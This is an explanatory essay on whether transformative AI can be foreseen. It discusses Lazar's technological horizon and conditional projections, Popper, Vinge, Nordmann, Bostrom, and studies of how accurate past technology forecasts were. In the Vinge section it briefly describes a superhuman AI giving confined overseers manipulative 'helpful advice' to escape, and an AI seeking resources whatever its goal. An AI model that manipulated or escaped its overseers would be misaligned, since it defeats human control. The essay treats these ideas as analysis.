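# Can Transformative AI Be Foreseen Today?

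## What would it mean to foresee transformative AI?

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that would change nearly every part of society quickly and radically. Researchers and philanthropic funders have used the term since about 2016, and economists have adopted it more recently. Governments and companies may have to prepare for TAI before anyone has built it, so it matters how much people can know about it beforehand. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar asked whether TAI lies within the "technological horizon", his term for the limit of the futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know now. His research group, the MINT Lab, describes the futures inside that limit as "meaningfully foreseeable today".

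Lazar came to the question through a dispute about a method called anticipatory ethics, which tries to identify the moral problems a new technology will raise, early enough to change its design. Critics say that taking powerful future AI seriously lends credence to the people selling it and draws attention away from harms already happening. They also say the predictions tend to be bad. Lazar agrees that several were, including the fear that AI-generated text and images would destroy democratic institutions on their own, and the older fear that recommendation algorithms would inevitably trap everyone in a filter bubble. In each case, forecasters inferred a social outcome from the properties of a technology, a mistake called technological determinism.

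He still thinks the work is unavoidable, because some harms will arrive faster than remedies for them. His main example is discrimination by machine learning. Researchers showed early on that careless use of these systems would disadvantage minorities, developers fixed or withdrew some of the worst ones, and the damage has so far been smaller than a reader of that literature would have feared. This is plausible but hard to check, because people who heed a warning remove the evidence that would have confirmed it. It is also an easy case, because the researchers were studying systems that already existed or were one step away, and TAI is by definition further off.

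### What counts as transformative

Lazar defines TAI as AI that changes nearly every sector of society, fast and radically, and whose abilities are so new that people today would struggle to predict them or their consequences in detail. One of his examples is an AI agent that reliably fills whole roles instead of doing single tasks, and perhaps sets its own goals. Another is AI that speeds up science so much that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compared it to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Unlike older definitions, Lazar's makes being hard to foresee part of what the term means.

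*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution, and most later writers start from this definition. Karnofsky knew that it left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed version, which an AI can satisfy in any of three ways, none of which requires a humanlike mind. It could do, unaided, everything that human scientists do to develop some other technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs, or more than half of world wages, in 2016, at roughly the cost of human workers. Or AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself become the main driver of the transition.

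Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Karnofsky wrote, later complained in a note that most people confused the comparison with popular talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" and pictured something much smaller. The note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, which changed far more after the industrial revolution than during the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

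Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found the comparison unclear for a different reason: technologies transform societies to very different degrees. What the cases share, they suggest, is practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. They then sort by how broad and how extreme the change is:

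- Narrowly transformative AI irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- Transformative AI irreversibly changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A pervasive rise in economic productivity would be one sign of it.
- Radically transformative AI also shifts the measures of human progress and well-being themselves, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

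What Karnofsky calls transformative AI, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call radically transformative AI. They use "transformative AI" for a considerably milder change, so when two people use the term, one may mean a change on the scale of electric light and the other a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

Some economists use an even stricter definition. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) both define transformative AI as machines that, unaided, perform every economically valuable task better than humans, and so would fully automate human labor if people used them. Others keep the historical comparison. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) adopts Karnofsky's wording and adds that the transition must be much faster than the earlier revolutions.

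Whether anyone can foresee TAI depends greatly on which level of transformation is meant. At the narrow level, there may be little technology left to predict. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of existing surveillance tools could be enough, and that this would depend more on politics than on engineering. At the level of electricity, there are several precedents; they list five clusters of transforming technologies since 1770, from coal and steam to computers and telecommunications. At the radical level, there are two precedents, and most of the first happened before anyone kept records.

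Full automation is easier to state than any of these, and one could tell fairly well whether a machine had achieved it, but it is a claim about what machines can do. An AI that could do every job, but that society declined to employ, would meet the economists' definition. It would not meet Lazar's definition or Karnofsky's shorter one, since both require that the transformation happen. Anyone who forecasts TAI in their sense has to forecast both the machine and society's response to it. Lazar seems to have seen this difficulty himself. *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, a later set of his lecture slides, lists transformative AI as an example of a definition by outcomes and adds, "Maybe too ambiguous?"

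### The technological horizon

Lazar puts two constraints on the futures that fall inside the horizon. The AI systems must be plausible extensions of those that exist today, and the society they enter must stay roughly as it is. Without the constraint on systems, the possibilities multiply and few rules remain to constrain speculation. People also can't adjust the design of a purely hypothetical machine, so the only way left to intervene would be to stop AI research altogether. Without the constraint on society, the forecaster has to invent a whole world along with the machine.

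The horizon therefore depends on how much AI and society change, not on a date. A machine built next year on wholly unfamiliar principles would lie beyond it. Even fifteen years from now, a much-improved language model could lie within it, provided that society had not changed too much.

Lazar's running example is the language model agent, a system that uses a large language model to carry out complex tasks without direct human supervision. Writing in early 2025, he sketched three futures for such agents. They might stall for years, because an impressive demonstration is much easier to produce than a reliable product. They might learn to use a computer about as well as a competent person. Or they might surpass humans in every dimension. He declined to say which was most likely, but placed all three inside the horizon because each extends technology that people can already study.

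Lazar could then examine what agents would do in the current economy, where large platform companies dominate and hold considerable power over their users. Agents extend the reach of whoever directs them, so if the platforms control the agents, power should tend to concentrate further. Lazar presents this as a hazard that someone could design against, and explicitly not as a prediction of where the world is heading. The point has held up, partly because it never depended on predicting which future would occur. Lazar's later slides list agents under "Locked in", able to do a significant share of computer-based work, so the slides no longer include the future in which agents stall for years, but they still include the worry about platforms.

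One of the three futures in the example has agents surpassing humans in every dimension, and Lazar later illustrates TAI with autonomous agents more capable than humans "in every dimension where comparison is possible". These look nearly the same, so if the agents in the example are inside the horizon, some of TAI seems to be inside it before the argument about TAI has begun. The difference is presumably autonomy, the capacity to choose goals as well as pursue them. Whether the TAI agents fall outside the horizon then depends largely on whether that capacity is an extension of current systems or a break with them.

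### Four things one might foresee

Foreseeing TAI could mean knowing whether it will come, when it will come, what it will be able to do, or how it will affect society. People often conflate these, but someone could know some of them without knowing the others.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts an example from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. By 1908 the automobile had arrived, and anyone who watched one drive past could see what it did. By Collingridge's account, though, nobody could have anticipated the air pollution, the trouble with lead in gasoline, the dependence on a non-renewable fuel or the changes in social life. An observer in 1908 had three of the four kinds of knowledge, namely that the car would come, when it would come and what it could do, but lacked knowledge of its consequences, which a legislator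 would have wanted most.

An economist can also have a respectable view about the effects of transformative AI without knowing when they will begin. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* considers three scenarios: people use AI as a tool, machines fully automate some essential tasks, and machines automate all of them. For each, it models how income divides between labor and capital, and how various policies would change that division. In the last scenario, the expected result is that labor's share falls steeply. Inequality then rises by default, because ownership of capital is far more concentrated than the ability to work. The analysis doesn't depend on when any of these scenarios would occur.

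Karnofsky offers a milder case. In a 2016 post, he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He also wrote that the question resembled those he considered nearly impossible to forecast, and that he had seen no data or arguments that should make anyone confident about timelines. He had a view on whether transformative AI was a serious possibility, but almost none on when it would arrive.

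Forecasting when TAI will arrive could mean forecasting when someone develops it or when it transforms society. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, points out that these dates differ. In between, companies have to build products on TAI and people have to change how they work, although the group thinks the interval could be short. The industrial revolution may have had a similar interval. Open Philanthropy suggests that its eventual effects may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, when most of them had not yet happened. If so, someone living in 1810 would have seen few of those effects even though the decisive events were over.

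### Conditional projection

Lazar tries to get around most of this ignorance by replacing unconditional predictions with conditional projections. These are claims about what would follow if AI reached a given capability, without claiming that it will. The analyst picks out a feature of the imagined system, places it in society as it exists today, and asks which good or bad outcomes it makes more likely. Lazar borrows the word "affordance" for such a feature, which makes an outcome more or less probable without making it inevitable.

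In the notation of probability, let *C* be the capability, *S* the present social setting and *H* some harm. A conditional projection is then the claim that

P(*H* | *C*, *S*) > P(*H* | not *C*, *S*).

The inequality does not include the probability of *C* itself, so a person who thinks *C* very unlikely can still accept it. Lazar can therefore reject the charge of hype. He also avoids technological determinism, because the formula includes *S*, which people can change.

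A conditional projection doesn't estimate the chance that *C* will happen. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing *H* needs that estimate as well, because even a grave harm warrants little spending if it follows from a near-impossible capability. When Lazar turns to TAI, he gives a loose estimate himself, appealing to a "non-trivial prospect" of its development within the next decade.

### Acting before the effects are known

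The automobile illustrates a general problem called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people could easily change it, but they know too little about its effects to say what to change. They learn more later, but Collingridge, quoted by Croy, writes that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." Croy attributes this to interdependence, because a mature technology is tied to so many others that changing it means changing many of them too. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* instead emphasizes the constituencies that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

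Collingridge thought better prediction would not solve the problem. He advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct, so that people discover mistakes quickly and undo them cheaply. Croy raises the good objection that ease of correction costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without predicting roughly how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. In 1908, for example, no one could have priced the monitoring of air pollution.

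Croy holds that foresight comes in degrees. People could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 much better than those of the car in 1908, because by 1990 they had lived with cars for most of a century. Lazar's question is close to asking which of these two cars TAI resembles. If TAI extends systems that people already use, in a society they already know, it is more like the electric car.

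The dilemma also assumes that knowledge builds up as the technology spreads. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open whether this will hold for AI. They note that milder transformations might come first and serve as warnings, or a radical one might come without them, and that preparing would look quite different in the two cases.

Anticipatory governance, the policy counterpart of anticipatory ethics, means preparing rules, institutions and safeguards before a technology's effects are known. Accounts differ on how much foresight this needs. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, the philosopher Nordmann describes it as preparedness that rests on knowledge of what may come, which is a demanding standard. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), which grew out of the American nanotechnology program, defines it as a capacity spread through society to manage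 emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". A society can build this capacity without knowing what it will have to handle, as towns do with fire brigades.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, applies a version to AI that is nearer to the second reading. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. Strategic intelligence is the most concerned with looking ahead, and it includes monitoring current AI incidents as well as imagining later ones. The paper recommends it especially for technologies with large effects and uncertain timelines. A government could start on most of the other elements without a forecast of TAI.

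### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How useful a forecast of TAI can be depends on the kind of ignorance involved. The standard distinction comes from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which reserves the word "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. An insurer, for example, knows roughly how many houses will burn down but not which ones. "Uncertainty" applies when nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is largely unique. Knight thought the difference so large that a measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all."

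TAI in Karnofsky's sense is a textbook case of uncertainty rather than risk, because its two precedents, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, are too few to yield usable frequencies. The milder definition also counts electricity and the steam engine as precedents, which brings the situation slightly closer to risk. The choice of definition therefore affects both the answer and the kind of estimate that is possible.

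Knight would not have concluded from this that Karnofsky's 10 percent is meaningless. He observed that people express their opinions as probabilities and then act on them as they would on any other probability, and that for a single isolated case there is "no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty". But the forecaster has no record to check the figure against. Two careful people can look at the same facts and put the chance at 10 percent and 60 percent, with no data that would settle their disagreement.

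Collingridge described a worse situation, which he called decision under ignorance. Croy explains that people in this situation cannot list all the possible future states of the world, so they cannot assign odds to them. Lazar's three futures for language model agents fall between uncertainty and ignorance, because he names the outcomes but gives no odds and says the list is incomplete.

### Lazar's two questions

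Lazar closes his essay with two questions that he expects to divide readers. Will TAI grow out of systems that resemble today's in the ways that matter? And when someone develops it, will the rest of the world still look roughly as it does now? These questions restate the two constraints on the horizon, so a firm no to either would put TAI outside it. Lazar thinks that answering yes to both vindicates anticipatory ethics for TAI, and that if the answers are no, the project is neither feasible nor urgent.

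Timing matters to both questions, though neither is about when TAI will arrive. Lazar expects a resemblance because TAI may well come within a decade, and the longer it takes, the more the machines and the society around them could change.

He answers yes to both. He expects TAI to resemble current systems in architecture about as closely as DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, resembles OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, and he considers the world's social structures comparatively stable at the largest scale. But he only "suspects" that TAI is within the horizon, and he acknowledges that reasonable experts disagree.

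## Is a transformative technology unforeseeable by definition?

Lazar only suspects that TAI lies within the technological horizon. Some people would disagree with him on principle, because they think nobody could foresee such a technology, however good the evidence about AI became. If they are right, there is little point in studying trends or past forecasts, so their arguments should come first.

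### The growth of knowledge

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, aimed his argument at Marxists and others who believed that they had found laws of historical development. He called this belief historicism. As the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts, he thought at first that he had shown only that historicism was a poor method. In his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he announced that he had refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The core of the refutation is short:

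1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

Few people would dispute the first premise. Popper's argument depends on the second, which he found convincing in itself because nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. A physicist who predicted the whole theory of relativity in 1890 would have discovered it by doing so.

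This is right about the content of discoveries, but people can sometimes know that a discovery is probably coming. The physicists who joined the Manhattan Project had good reason to expect an atomic bomb before they knew how to build one. People can also sometimes know roughly how fast a field is moving. For decades, chip makers planned around computing power that nobody yet knew how to deliver.

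They can also know that certain things will stay impossible whatever anyone discovers. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. Twelve bounces multiply it by roughly 244 million, which turns an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. No future scientist or machine will predict the ball's path much beyond that, because none can measure its starting position finely enough.

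Popper also accepted predictions that certain developments would follow under certain conditions. He distinguished a forecast that a typhoon is coming from advice on how to build a shelter that would withstand one. Lazar's conditional projections are much more like the advice about the shelter. A critique of Popper at Mises Wire mentions a similar defense of Marx, that he described tendencies and never said they were inevitable. If so, Popper was wrong to count Marx as a historicist.

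Popper's argument therefore matters more for some kinds of TAI than for others. If AI transforms society by doing existing jobs more cheaply, an economist can model how that would divide income between workers and owners without knowing about any future discovery, except that someone has built the machine. But if AI transforms society by speeding up science, as Amodei imagines, the transformation consists largely of discoveries, and Popper's argument applies to most of it. A forecaster could predict that medicine would advance faster, but not which diseases would become curable or what new weapons would become possible.

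Popper also objected to predicting the future from a single historical process. In a passage that the website Farnam Street quotes, he wrote that watching one caterpillar develop, however carefully, would not help anyone predict that it will become a butterfly. This seems right if the observer only measures the caterpillar's length every day, but less clearly right if the observer dissects it, because a mature caterpillar already has the beginnings of wings inside. Someone who has seen other caterpillars turn into butterflies could easily predict the change. Forecasters of TAI have very few earlier cases to learn from, so they have to rely mostly on the equivalent of dissection, which is understanding why AI systems improve as well as recording that they do.

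### Minds greater than ours

A more specific argument concerns intelligence. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, argued that people would soon create minds greater than their own and that the result would be a "singularity", a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." Applied to TAI, the argument goes like this:

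1. TAI will consist of minds greater than ours or will lead to them, and those minds will then drive progress.
2. Nobody can predict what a greater mind will do, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent.
3. So once TAI exists, people's models of the future will be useless.

Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, had run into the problem as a novelist. He never wrote the story he considered important, about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, but he once tried something similar. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on an AI alignment website, reproduces his account. The editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." By 1993 Vinge thought that science-fiction writers in general were facing "an opaque wall across the future".

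The first premise is not true of everything people call TAI. Karnofsky's definition includes AI that does most jobs at about the cost of a human worker, and such an AI need not be more intelligent than the workers it replaces. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a humanlike mind running much faster, from strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind would arrive at any human insight even if it ran for a thousand years. His reasons for expecting people's models to fail apply mainly to strong superhumanity. A million fast but otherwise ordinary engineers would be very disruptive, but people know a fair amount about what engineers do.

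The second premise is more or less correct. Arbital illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they must have given up the ability to predict its moves when they built it.

But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the programmers still knew that Deep Blue would try to win and had good reason to expect it to beat most people. This is an example of "Vingean uncertainty," in which someone grows less sure of an agent's actions and more sure of their result as the agent becomes more capable.

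It may seem odd that anyone could be surer of the end of a game than of the next move. Arbital explains it with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each turn, you write down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each of them 5 percent. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using your probabilities. For every move *m*,

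P(*m* | Deep Blue) = P(*m* | RandomBlue),

so your expectations about the next move are the same for both programs. You would nevertheless expect to lose to Deep Blue and to have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

If Deep Blue plays a move that you thought was poor, you have probably missed something and your position is worse than you believed, because Deep Blue plays whichever move it rates highest. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has probably blundered. The probabilities of individual moves leave out that Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win, and no human can work through all the possible games to recover that information.

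Vinge used this kind of reasoning himself, even though his paper says people's models of superhuman minds will fail. To argue that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine, he asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than the reader does. Over the years, he wrote, the reader would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He predicted the escape without needing to say what the advice would be.

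The chess example works because everyone knows Deep Blue's goal and the rules. If you don't know whether it is playing ordinary chess or giveaway chess, where players try to lose all their pieces, you can't predict the moves or the final position. Learning that Deep Blue is very good won't help much. Arbital replies that people can infer something even without knowing the goal. If explorers found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried energy efficiently, whatever the energy was for. By the same reasoning, one might expect a capable AI with almost any goal to look for energy and other resources. This inference is useful, but it would give a legislator little idea of what life with the machine would be like.

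Knowing the goal is often not enough either. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* points out that someone who can predict that a superintelligence will achieve its goals still can't predict its specific actions, and therefore can't predict their side effects. Side effects matter a great deal in technology, unlike in chess, where only the result counts. The makers of early cars succeeded in their goal of moving people around, but cars also brought the smog and lead that Collingridge complained about.

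The effects of TAI are also hard to foresee because it would enter a world with many players. If two copies of Deep Blue play each other, a spectator knows that both are built to win but still can't say which will. The rules might change too. Lazar expects that AI agents, which would deal with one another far faster and more often than people do, would give rise to new institutions and conventions, possibly including new kinds of money and language. Unlike chess, which has three possible results, a society with TAI has no known list of possible outcomes.

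So the reply to Vinge succeeds for a narrow class of predictions, such as which side will win a contest with a fixed aim and fixed rules. In even simpler settings, people can predict more. Arbital notes that in a sufficiently simple and closed domain, people may already know the best possible play, which leaves a superhuman player no room to surprise them. People already know the best play in tic-tac-toe, so no player can be superhuman at it. Most of what governments want to know about TAI involves complex, open domains.

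### Losing the "if"

In *If and Then*, a paper about nanotechnology and human enhancement, Nordmann (2007) complained instead that ethicists had stopped noticing how little they knew about the future. A typical statement in the literature on these subjects began with a possible development, such as a cure for aging, and made it look like more than a possibility by moving on to a moral problem that seemed to need attention at once.

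Nordmann's clearest example concerns aging. If a treatment could ever end aging, people would have to ask whether withholding it amounted to murder. He thought this conditional was perfectly legitimate, but it easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

In the notation of conditional projection, the mistake is to treat P(*H* | *C*, *S*), the chance of a harm if some capability arrives, as P(*H*), the overall chance of that harm. If a capability has a 1 percent chance of arriving and would bring a 50 percent chance of disaster, it adds about half a percentage point to the overall risk, but someone who forgets that the 50 percent is conditional will prepare as though it added 50 points.

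Nordmann contrasted this with the debate about global warming, where people took the conditional "if current trends continue, the Netherlands will be submerged" as a reason to find out whether the trends would continue and whether anyone could stop them. He remarked that nobody was calling for an ethics of life underwater. He also objected that ethical concern is scarce, and that speculative ethics diverts it from present problems to incredible futures. Finally, he argued that some questions in speculative ethics make no sense, because people cannot really imagine being something other than what they are, and so have no standpoint from which to judge whether a radically enhanced humanity would be better off.

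The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered him in 2008. She argued that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and would rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. She called speculation a red herring because what matters is whether ethicists and scientists direct their efforts at whatever is most valuable, which need not be the most likely problem. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a sufficiently terrible outcome can justify preparation even if it is very improbable.

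I think Roache has the stronger argument about scarcity, but it depends on people being able to say roughly how improbable an outcome is, and they often can't do that for a technology without precedents. She did not answer the objection about intelligibility, saying in a note that the problem arguably doesn't exist and that she had no room to explain why.

Lazar's answer overlaps with hers. He says that attention isn't a fixed quantity, so worrying about one problem need not take attention away from another, and that conditional projections "cannot plausibly contribute to AI hype." The second claim is too strong. Someone who states a conditional isn't asserting that its condition will be met, but Nordmann's point was that readers forget this, and so do writers. A safer claim is that a projection need not contribute to hype if its author states how likely the condition is, or admits to not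 knowing.

Nordmann's examples have had mixed results so far. One of his targets was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann likened this to the creationist argument that if biologists can't prove evolution with complete certainty, they should give creationism the same standing. The comparison now looks unfair, and ethicists who followed his advice in 2007 would have ignored AI when they had plenty of time to think about it. But the same paper also discusses immortality and an age of abundance brought about by molecular manufacturing, and neither seems close. Someone who had prepared for everything it discusses would have wasted much of the effort.

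Nordmann did suggest that an extrapolation is reasonable if people are already funding research based on it. TAI easily passes this test, since companies are spending enormous sums to build more general and more capable AI. Ethicists can then treat the vision of TAI as something that affects the present, and ask whether it is credible and why anyone should accept it.

Lazar's most cautious method for studying TAI is nearly the same. He suggests criticizing an organization's picture of the future on its own terms. If a company says it is building safe superintelligence but has not considered how the public could keep democratic control over it, people have grounds to object today without having to predict what the superintelligence would do.

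Several other writers have sought a compromise by limiting what speculation is used for. Armin Grunwald, writing about the same nanotechnology debate, concluded that speculation has a place once someone has clarified what kind of knowledge it rests on, but that it never counts as applied ethics. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School proposes that the more a writer has to guess about a technology's features, the more the inquiry should stick to theory. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* similarly argues that unrealistic cases are easier to justify in basic moral philosophy than in applied ethics, though even in basic moral philosophy their use requires a reason to think that moral principles hold in such extreme circumstances.

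This is sensible, but it leaves a gap in the case of TAI. A theorist can usefully ask what would happen to the idea of equality if some agents could copy and merge themselves, which is one of Lazar's examples. But a government deciding whether to fund an inspectorate needs a recommendation, and may need it while people can still only guess at many features of the technology.

### The words "in detail"

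Lazar's own definition seems to put TAI out of reach without any help from other philosophers:

1. TAI has capabilities whose contours and effects are hard to anticipate in detail from the present.
2. The technological horizon contains only futures that people can understand reasonably well from the present.
3. So TAI lies beyond the horizon.

Lazar's position is consistent if we stress the words "in detail" in his definition. The definition then rules out only detailed knowledge, while his horizon requires only a coarser kind. A doctor, for example, may know that a patient's disease will get worse over several years without knowing which symptom will come next.

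But Lazar himself describes a case where even the coarser kind seems to be missing. He says that predicting what people could do with an AI that made radical scientific progress possible would be like predicting the outcome of asking a genie for infinite wishes. A bystander couldn't describe the world after the wishes, even in outline, because that depends on who is wishing and what they want. She could still predict that whoever held the lamp would become extremely powerful and that other people would try to take it. She might also conclude that rules about who may use the lamp would matter more than rules about any single wish.

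The qualifier "in detail" therefore resolves Lazar's difficulty for only some questions. It works for questions about control, such as whether a few companies would gain power over everyone else, which his work on AI agents mostly deals with. It doesn't work for questions about what a greatly accelerated science would produce, because people can't foresee even the outline. The comparison with a genie makes forecasting look somewhat harder than it is. A genie could tell you where the pinball will end up, and an AI could not, so a forecaster can at least rule some things out.

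The definition also has the odd consequence that whether a system counts as TAI depends on how much people know, because TAI must be hard to anticipate from where people stand now. If researchers learned to predict a system's capabilities and effects very well, it would stop being TAI, even if it went on to transform every sector of the economy. Anticipatory ethics could then never fully succeed with TAI, because a system that was fully anticipated would no longer count as TAI. It would be simpler to define TAI by the size and speed of the change and to investigate how hard it is to foresee.

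Even then, Lazar's way of making projections would still have a problem. He usually keeps society roughly as it is and varies only the AI. He concedes that this would be the riskier choice for TAI, because a technology that affects everything will change society too. He recommends working out step by step how TAI would turn present institutions into new ones. That is reasonable, but each step depends on the one before, so errors can build up. A projection about the first year after TAI arrives could be well inside the horizon while one about the tenth year is outside it.

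### Deciding in the dark

If the later effects of TAI are obscure, people still have to decide what to do before those effects become clear. In the chapter *Technological revolutions: Ethics and policy in the dark*, Bostrom (2007) gives three reasons why a technological revolution is hard to assess near its beginning. Its long-term effects are unpredictable, it is unclear how much anybody's choices influence its course, and it may change the culture, and perhaps even the human nature, of the people who will later judge it.

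Bostrom's *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006) proposes imagining today's methods for assessing new technologies applied at the start of an earlier revolution. One of his cases is Gutenberg's printing press, which he dates to 1448. The press helped bring about the Reformation, the scientific revolution and mass literacy, and an improved version later printed *Mein Kampf*. A thoughtful person in Gutenberg's workshop might have predicted cheaper books, less work for scribes and more difficulty suppressing texts, but it is hard to see how that person could have predicted modern science.

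Bostrom expects the exercise to make people more modest about long-term prediction, but also to show them which effects to look for. Assessments tend to overlook effects on culture, the balance of power between states, what people want and population size. He suggests that the most important thing to watch may be the further technologies that a new technology makes possible. For example, the American military network ARPANET became the internet.

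Even so, he did not give up on prediction. In *The Future of Humanity*, he argues that people need realistic pictures of the future to make sound decisions, and that these should include the distant and global future because some of what people do now has effects on that scale.

His most practical suggestion is to focus more on the institutions that gather information, decide on regulation and research funding, and carry out those decisions. These institutions can be useful whichever future arrives, so nobody has to forecast TAI correctly before improving them. A government can hire technical staff or set up a system for reporting accidents without knowing much about what is coming, because these measures are fairly cheap and would be useful anyway. But a decision to delay a valuable technology for five years would depend on how likely the danger was and how bad it would be, because waiting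 would mean giving up large benefits.

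## How accurate have forecasts of technology and of AI been?

A government that wants to know how likely TAI is, and how soon it might come, has to rely on forecasts. How far to trust them depends partly on how accurate earlier forecasts were. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that most arguments about that accuracy were anecdotal, with optimists listing a few old predictions that look prescient and pessimists listing a few that failed badly. A few researchers have taken the more useful approach of scoring every forecast in a collection of old ones.

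### Scoring old predictions

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experienced technologists graded each item on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" down to "What were they thinking?" About 45 percent of the items received an average grade of at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had come true. The panel gave some of its best grades to the pervasive use of computers in business and to satellites that broadcast directly into homes. It gave some of its worst to human hibernation and to the use of nuclear explosives in mining.

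Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates, which is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, inferred a clearer figure from the book's second list, which has 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener would have bet on these at odds from 1:5 to 5:1, and odds of 5:1 in favor are a probability of about 83 percent. If everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, they must have given each of the original 100 innovations a chance above 83 percent.

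Albright also found that about 80 percent of the predictions about computing and communications came true, while no other field did better than about half. He suggested that computers had already been getting cheaper and more capable at a steady rate by 1967, so forecasters could extend that trend, whereas they had no such trend to extend for hibernation.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap. They took 81 forecasts, nearly all for 2020, made between 1991 and 2000 by five writers, one of them a novelist. Ten senior Army scientists scored how far each forecast had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about gathering, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65.

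This should encourage anyone who wants to forecast AI, since AI is an information technology and people measure its progress closely. But the test was fairly easy. A technology counted as having arrived if anyone in the world had sold it, used it experimentally or qualified a working system by 2020, so a forecast that came true fifteen years early scored as well as one that was on time. Kott and Perconti also did not try to count technologies that nobody had predicted. They call this a profound limitation, because failing to foresee a weapon can harm a country as much as expecting one that never comes. Albright's study has the same gap, since he could only grade the forecasts that Kahn and Wiener listed.

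Another problem with applying the result to TAI is that Lazar defines TAI by its impact, while Kott and Perconti measured only whether a technology was ready. They deliberately left out adoption and impact to avoid mixing up engineering with markets and politics. The little evidence about forecasts of impact is discouraging. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about technology itself. Specialists in the relevant field did no better than anyone else.

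In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that forecasts were less accurate when they were made further ahead. They allowed each forecast a margin of 30 percent of its length, so an event forecast ten years ahead had to happen within three years of the predicted date. Forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38 or 39 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for longer ones.

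One of the same researchers later found no such decline. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) reviewed 16 documents, including UN population projections, NASA studies and Kahn and Wiener's book, and was able to check 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead. By the same 30 percent rule, 34 percent succeeded at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years, and 36 percent beyond that. But the allowed margin grows with the distance, so a forecast made thirty years ahead could miss by nine years and still pass. The similar rates therefore don't show that the distant future is as easy to predict as the near future.

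Mullins found bigger differences between methods. Forecasters who extended quantitative trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for those who collected expert opinion. But almost all the expert opinion came from one 1964 study by the research institute RAND, so the low figure may reflect that study more than experts in general. Forecasts about the economy had the lowest success rate of any field, at 18 percent. Over the whole collection, forecasters were about as likely to name a date too early as too late.

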